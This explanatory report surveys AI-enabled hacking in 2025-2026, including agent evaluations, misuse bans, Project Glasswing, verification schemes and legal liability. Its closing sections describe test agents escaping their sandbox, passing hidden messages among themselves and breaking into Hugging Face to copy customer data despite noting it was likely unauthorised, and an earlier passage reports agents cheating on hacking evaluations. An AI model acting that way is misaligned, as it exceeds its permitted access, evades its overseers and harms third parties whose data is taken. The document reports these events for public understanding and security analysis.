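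Avoiding detection may be harder for agents than carrying out an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. This fits Google's observation that attackers who use agents give up stealth for speed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two organisations may define a hardened target differently, and AISI's agents had a head start.

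An active defender can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper from Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. These are the vendor's own figures, and the wide spread suggests that results depend heavily on the setup. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

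Agents can also do well on a test by cheating. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators therefore have to check how an agent reached the goal before counting a run as a success.

The attacker in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5, but the OALABS researchers thought a less restricted Chinese model could have done the same work. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, gets about as far on the range The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 did, at an estimated $46 a run. This supports the researchers' view, although they had a different Chinese model in mind. Across its tests, AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

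### How long a task an agent can finish

Completing one cyber range shows only that a model can handle that range. To compare models over time, the non-profit evaluator METR times skilled people on tasks of many lengths, runs each model on the same tasks and plots its success rate against the human times. A model's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which its success rate is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

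In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

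Half the time is too unreliable for some purposes and more than enough for others. If errors occur at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation for a chain of steps, a 50% horizon of *h* hours means that a task of *t* hours succeeds with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). For a horizon of 27 hours:

| Success rate the operator needs | Longest task, in skilled human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes |
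| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 5% | 117 hours |

A company that wants an agent to handle its payroll might need the success rate in the first row, while a criminal with a thousand possible victims can use the rate in the last row. Real success rates won't follow this curve exactly, and the last row is the least certain because it is far beyond the measured horizon.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied the method to hacking, with a stricter standard of 80% success. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Aurora used, could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This fits Aurora's experience of an agent that saved time on manual steps but often failed at first. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months,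 and the next two leading models then did better than that trend.

AISI is running out of tasks hard enough for this method. Only six in its set take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the number allowed for a cyber range. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

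The tasks also need answers that a computer or an examiner can check. A time horizon is therefore a much better measure of how well an agent writes exploits than of how well it judges what a stolen document is worth.

### People with and without AI

The agent works alone in all these tests, so they measure uplift only indirectly. To measure it directly, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't, as Hong and colleagues did in biology.

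Meta, which makes the Llama models, ran an early hacking trial of this kind, described in *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The company recruited 62 of its employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. They first attempted a hacking exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

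This is weak evidence about current agents. Llama 3 answered questions as a chatbot and did not run the attack. Everyone used the AI in the second exercise, so any benefit from it is hard to separate from the effects of practice or tiredness. A better design would assign people to the two conditions at random.

It would also need many more people. Suppose AI raised the share of novices who complete an exercise from 20% to 30%. A trial would need about 290 people in each group, more than nine times as many as Meta had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Skilled hackers are harder to recruit than students, and their time is expensive.

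Such a trial is now hardly necessary for some tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy every time without help, so a novice with the same starting access and the model without its safeguards could very probably do so too, but almost no novice could do it without the model. A trial would be more useful for the parts of a crime that agents don't finish by themselves, such as choosing victims, staying hidden and getting paid. It could also test how much an expert adds to an agent, which would help settle whether skilled attackers gain more from agents than newcomers do.

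### What 832 banned accounts can show

AI companies can observe real attackers, which is not possible in a laboratory. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

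The score includes up to 35 points for the person's apparent intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much help the model and its interface could provide, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but other changes could explain some of this rise. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, and because the score includes the model's ability to help, the same request could score higher in the second half. If many accounts were just below the boundary for medium risk, a small general increase in scores would have moved a large share of them across it.

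The techniques people used changed less than the ratings did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated exfiltration 6.2% more common, while building attack tools became 12% less common. These changes suggest more work inside victims' networks, as Guru and colleagues argue, but they are modest.

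Anthropic chose the accounts, designed and applied the score, and used its own model to grade each person's skill. The telecoms company Verizon published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so this was not an independent check. Removing the skill grade barely changed the ranking of the accounts, but that doesn't show whether high-scoring accounts caused more harm. Checking this would require information from victims.

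The sample is also limited to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. About 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code. That figure may overstate how common coding agents are among attackers, because using an agent to run commands leaves a much fuller record than asking a chatbot a few questions. One person may have had several accounts.

Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, while 69% used it to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. GTG-1002 and the operator in Mexico, whose agents worked deep inside other people's systems, were therefore unusual among the people Anthropic banned. Some of the others may have moved between machines by hand or with another model, and many probably never broke into a network.

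GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to its scaffold, which let the agent connect many ordinary steps into a single operation. A count of techniques doesn't reflect this, much as the number of commands was a poor measure of how much work the agent saved in Mexico.

### More activity does not always mean more results

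In ordinary software development, AI can increase activity much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it approved. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, total output is multiplied by

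1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

An increase of 180% means *k* is 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. This fit is rough because 180% is the largest effect in the study and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

Extortion could have a similar bottleneck. Suppose that breaking in and sorting the stolen data make up 60% of the work behind each ransom payment, and that agents do this part ten times faster. The extortionist could then collect about 2.2 times as many payments in the same time. Even if the agents worked instantly, the increase would be limited to 2.5 times, because negotiating the ransom and laundering the money would take as long as before.

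Some public cases show such a gap. The OALABS attacker breached 14 companies and had no known income, and most of the supposed exploits that appeared after the PHP repairs were useless. The banned accounts may show it too, since far more people built attack tools with Claude than used it to move through a victim's network. But some people build tools to sell them, and Anthropic can't see what happens to a tool after it leaves the account.

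Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents can adapt an attack to each of thousands of targets so cheaply that even a low success rate is profitable. This is a reason to expect that a gap would not protect many victims. The paper contains no measurements of real attackers, but the Cairn campaign later that year fits its argument well.

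The argument applies best to crimes that need little human effort after the break-in, such as stealing card numbers. If break-ins became easy, though, an extortionist would soon have more victims than they could negotiate with.

The comparison with software also has a limit. Ten times as much software won't attract ten times as many users, because people download a program only if they want it, but a thief doesn't need the victim's cooperation. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for extortion, where the victim has to agree to pay, and narrowest for theft and the exposure of private data.

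## Limits on access, and how defenders and the law respond

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and the company had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing this ability.

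According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went instead to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the makers of widely used software to fix the flaws in their products first. One fix to an operating system can protect everyone who installs it.

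In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (rated high or critical) in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

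Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Here the repairs fell far behind:

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious flaws, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws among those checked | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
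| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Most of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

By September the backlog had grown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which about 2,500 had been reported to maintainers and 202 were marked as fixed. At about 500 reports a month, reporting the rest would take nearly four years, though many may be minor or false. Garrity also found that the model overrated the severity of its discoveries. It classed 91.5% of one group of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers classed 51.3%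 as serious.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. His count of fixes may be too low, because Anthropic's dashboard shows 421 and he could not reconcile the two counts. Even 421 is under 2% of the findings.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic withheld them because attackers could use any flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests give Anthropic some support on this point, although GPT-5.5 soon did about as well in them.

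### Checking the person instead of the request

Most people use models that are sold to the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI train these models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers that can block a reply even when the model would have given it. Their staff can also investigate and ban accounts.

Refusals and classifiers depend mainly on the content of a request, which is often the same for an attacker and a defender. Even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate users, because they send most of the requests. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the others. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of its blocks are mistakes.

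Exempting users whose identity the company has checked reduces these mistakes. If verified users sent 80% of the legitimate requests, wrongful blocks would fall to about 400, and the classifier would still stop the 95 malicious requests. But a criminal may get verified or take over a verified account.

A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, had some work blocked by Claude one morning and got it approved that afternoon. The researcher describes the system as "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification".

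Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
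| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof. Without that, it needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Every tier bans extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

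These rules favour established firms. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't get Red Team Access, and a new company may have to wait a year. Approved users can still be wrongly blocked. Unless they have an exemption, they also have to let Anthropic keep records of their work, which may be awkward for a firm that handles confidential information.

People who don't apply for verification can still use Claude to review code, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

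OpenAI was initially more open than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to give verified defenders a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with Anthropic's choice of a much smaller group. The two companies' schemes have since become similar. OpenAI's, now called Daybreak, has Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI must verify individuals' identities, and account requirements include hardware security keys. OpenAI says approval also depends on the intended use and on whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

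As a result, two AI companies now help decide which security firms get the best tools, a concern Axios raised in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A firm that fails the checks may lose customers to one that passes, even if their staff are equally skilled.

### Stolen keys, resellers and other models

Identity checks do little against someone who uses an API key stolen from a real customer. A stolen key saves the thief the cost of the model and can be sold. Anthropic points out that it also makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

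Anthropic requires members of its verification scheme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access. The seven-day rule would have ended that three-week spree within a week, but it doesn't protect ordinary customers.

Unauthorised resellers also use stolen keys to offer cheap access to Claude, switching to a new key when the old one stops working. Their customers can't be sure they are getting Claude. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

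Some criminals want access to models that are not on general sale. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from a company that supplies AI services and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker's stated goal was an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic says its own systems were never breached. The attempt still shows a weakness of restricted release, because every supplier, tester or partner with special access is another place someone could steal it from.

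An attacker who uses an open-weight model doesn't need a key. The model's maker can't ban anyone who has downloaded it, and users can run it without a classifier. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. At that pace, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would be available between August and November 2026. The gap may be longer or shorter for this model, but the estimate suggests that a restricted release gives defenders months rather than years, which makes the backlog of unfixed flaws more worrying.

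A ban also stops only the part of an operation that depends on the provider. Programs an agent has already written keep working, and the phone surveillance platform in Mali runs on local models. Attackers often use models from more than one company, as the operator in Mexico did.

Bans still slow attackers down, and the investigations behind them give other companies and the authorities information they would not otherwise have. Bans probably deter beginners most, since they may struggle to rebuild an operation around another model.

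### Why the strongest models are missing from the misuse cases

Almost all the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos class was an illicit attempt at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos models will do for a hacker.

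The safeguards may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version for wider use, only in June. Criminals therefore had less than three months to misuse Fable 5 before the report's coverage ended in August. They may also have had little need for it, because weaker models had already helped them break into dozens of organisations.

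The main objection to this finding is that a company can report only the misuse it detects. Someone skilled enough to get past the safeguards on a strong model may also be better at avoiding detection. The finding is good evidence that the strongest Claude models were not used in the known attacks of this period, but much weaker evidence that nobody misused them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

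Attackers and defenders faced the same problem at the same time with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers found the flaws in audits that used AI. Once the fixes were public, anyone with an agent could try to work out how to exploit the flaws.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attack attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Heavy activity began soon after the patches came out. By the morning of 26 October, one research group had recorded over 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

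Very little of this seems to have worked. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had set up to be easy to exploit. Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws but withdrew the claim two days later. As of 26 October, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation and no sign of mass exploitation.

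Hundreds of purported exploits had appeared online, but the security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that, as far as he could tell, none of the public ones worked. He attributed this to luck, because the flaws happened to be unusually hard to exploit. Two security companies had reportedly written working exploits and kept them private. One of them, Trail of Bits, said its exploit worked against servers with normal settings.

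The episode is therefore weak evidence that defenders will usually win such races. Experts could exploit the flaws within days of the repairs. Criminals with the same skill would have had no reason to publish their method, so public exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have. Criminals succeeded with exploit_agent, the automated system that Google described the following month. It may have had easier flaws to work with, but websites can't count on the next PHP flaw being as difficult as these.

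The warnings got many organisations to update quickly, which may have prevented some break-ins. It is hard to tell how many, because the attacker fails to get in whether the exploit itself doesn't work or the update blocks it.

Later reports focused more on the repairs than on the attacks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. AI may have drawn attention to it, but someone still had to find the time to fix it, as with the flaws from Project Glasswing. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) described a further flaw that reopened the same line of attack in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

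### When a user tells an agent to commit a crime

An agent is not a person in law, so a court can't convict it. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to break into a computer is in much the same legal position as someone who uses any other program. California's computer crime law applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes [it] to be accessed". The quoted words fit an operator who gives an agent a target and leaves it to work.

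Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an operator can be guilty without having chosen each victim, because the intent to gain unauthorised access need not be directed at any particular computer. The hacker on Cairn, who described a kind of target and let agents look for a way in, probably could not argue as a defence that the agents had picked the method or even the site.

Intent may be easier to prove than in older hacking cases. A program that scans for flaws could belong to a criminal or a security tester, but an agent's session record may contain written instructions to steal data and estimate its value. Police still have to find the suspect and arrange extradition if the suspect lives abroad.

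The law is less settled when a user asks for something lawful and the agent breaks the law to get it. Hacking offences generally require knowledge or intent. If a user asks an agent to find a cheap train ticket and it breaks into the ticket seller's database, the user has caused the break-in without meaning to. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the user had seen the agent do this before, or had watched the break-in and let it continue.

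### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and an unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. Each task required an agent to exploit a piece of software inside an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden answer.

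The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for the answers elsewhere. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, and left messages for one another in a shared software store that they were not supposed to use for communication. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in these messages.

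On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Over the next few days, agents used these details and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and copy some private data. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. The attack gained them nothing in the test, because most already had the hidden answers. Those agents continued only because they wrongly believed they also had to show the intended method.

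OpenAI calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed", but people's decisions allowed them to happen. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and their unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance. Testing resumed after that incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July.

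California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Unlike the attackers in the earlier cases, who wanted the break-ins and tried to hide them, OpenAI did not intend to enter Hugging Face, so the legal argument is about what it should have known and prevented.

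Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but made only 27 public. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the court-ordered changes could matter far more to OpenAI.

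OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out. The company says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem doesn't excuse weak precautions, and it could support the claim that the risk was foreseeable.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

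The non-profit may have the harder case, because it has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company says it did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. California's claims depend more on the company's precautions and public statements. The non-profit cites a state law, in force since January 2026, to answer the argument that the agents did the hacking. The law bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

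The word "used" could extend this rule to ordinary customers. The user whose agent broke into a ticket seller's database might never face a criminal charge. But if the seller sued in California, the user could not escape the claim just by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The seller would still have to prove its case, including that the user was legally at fault.
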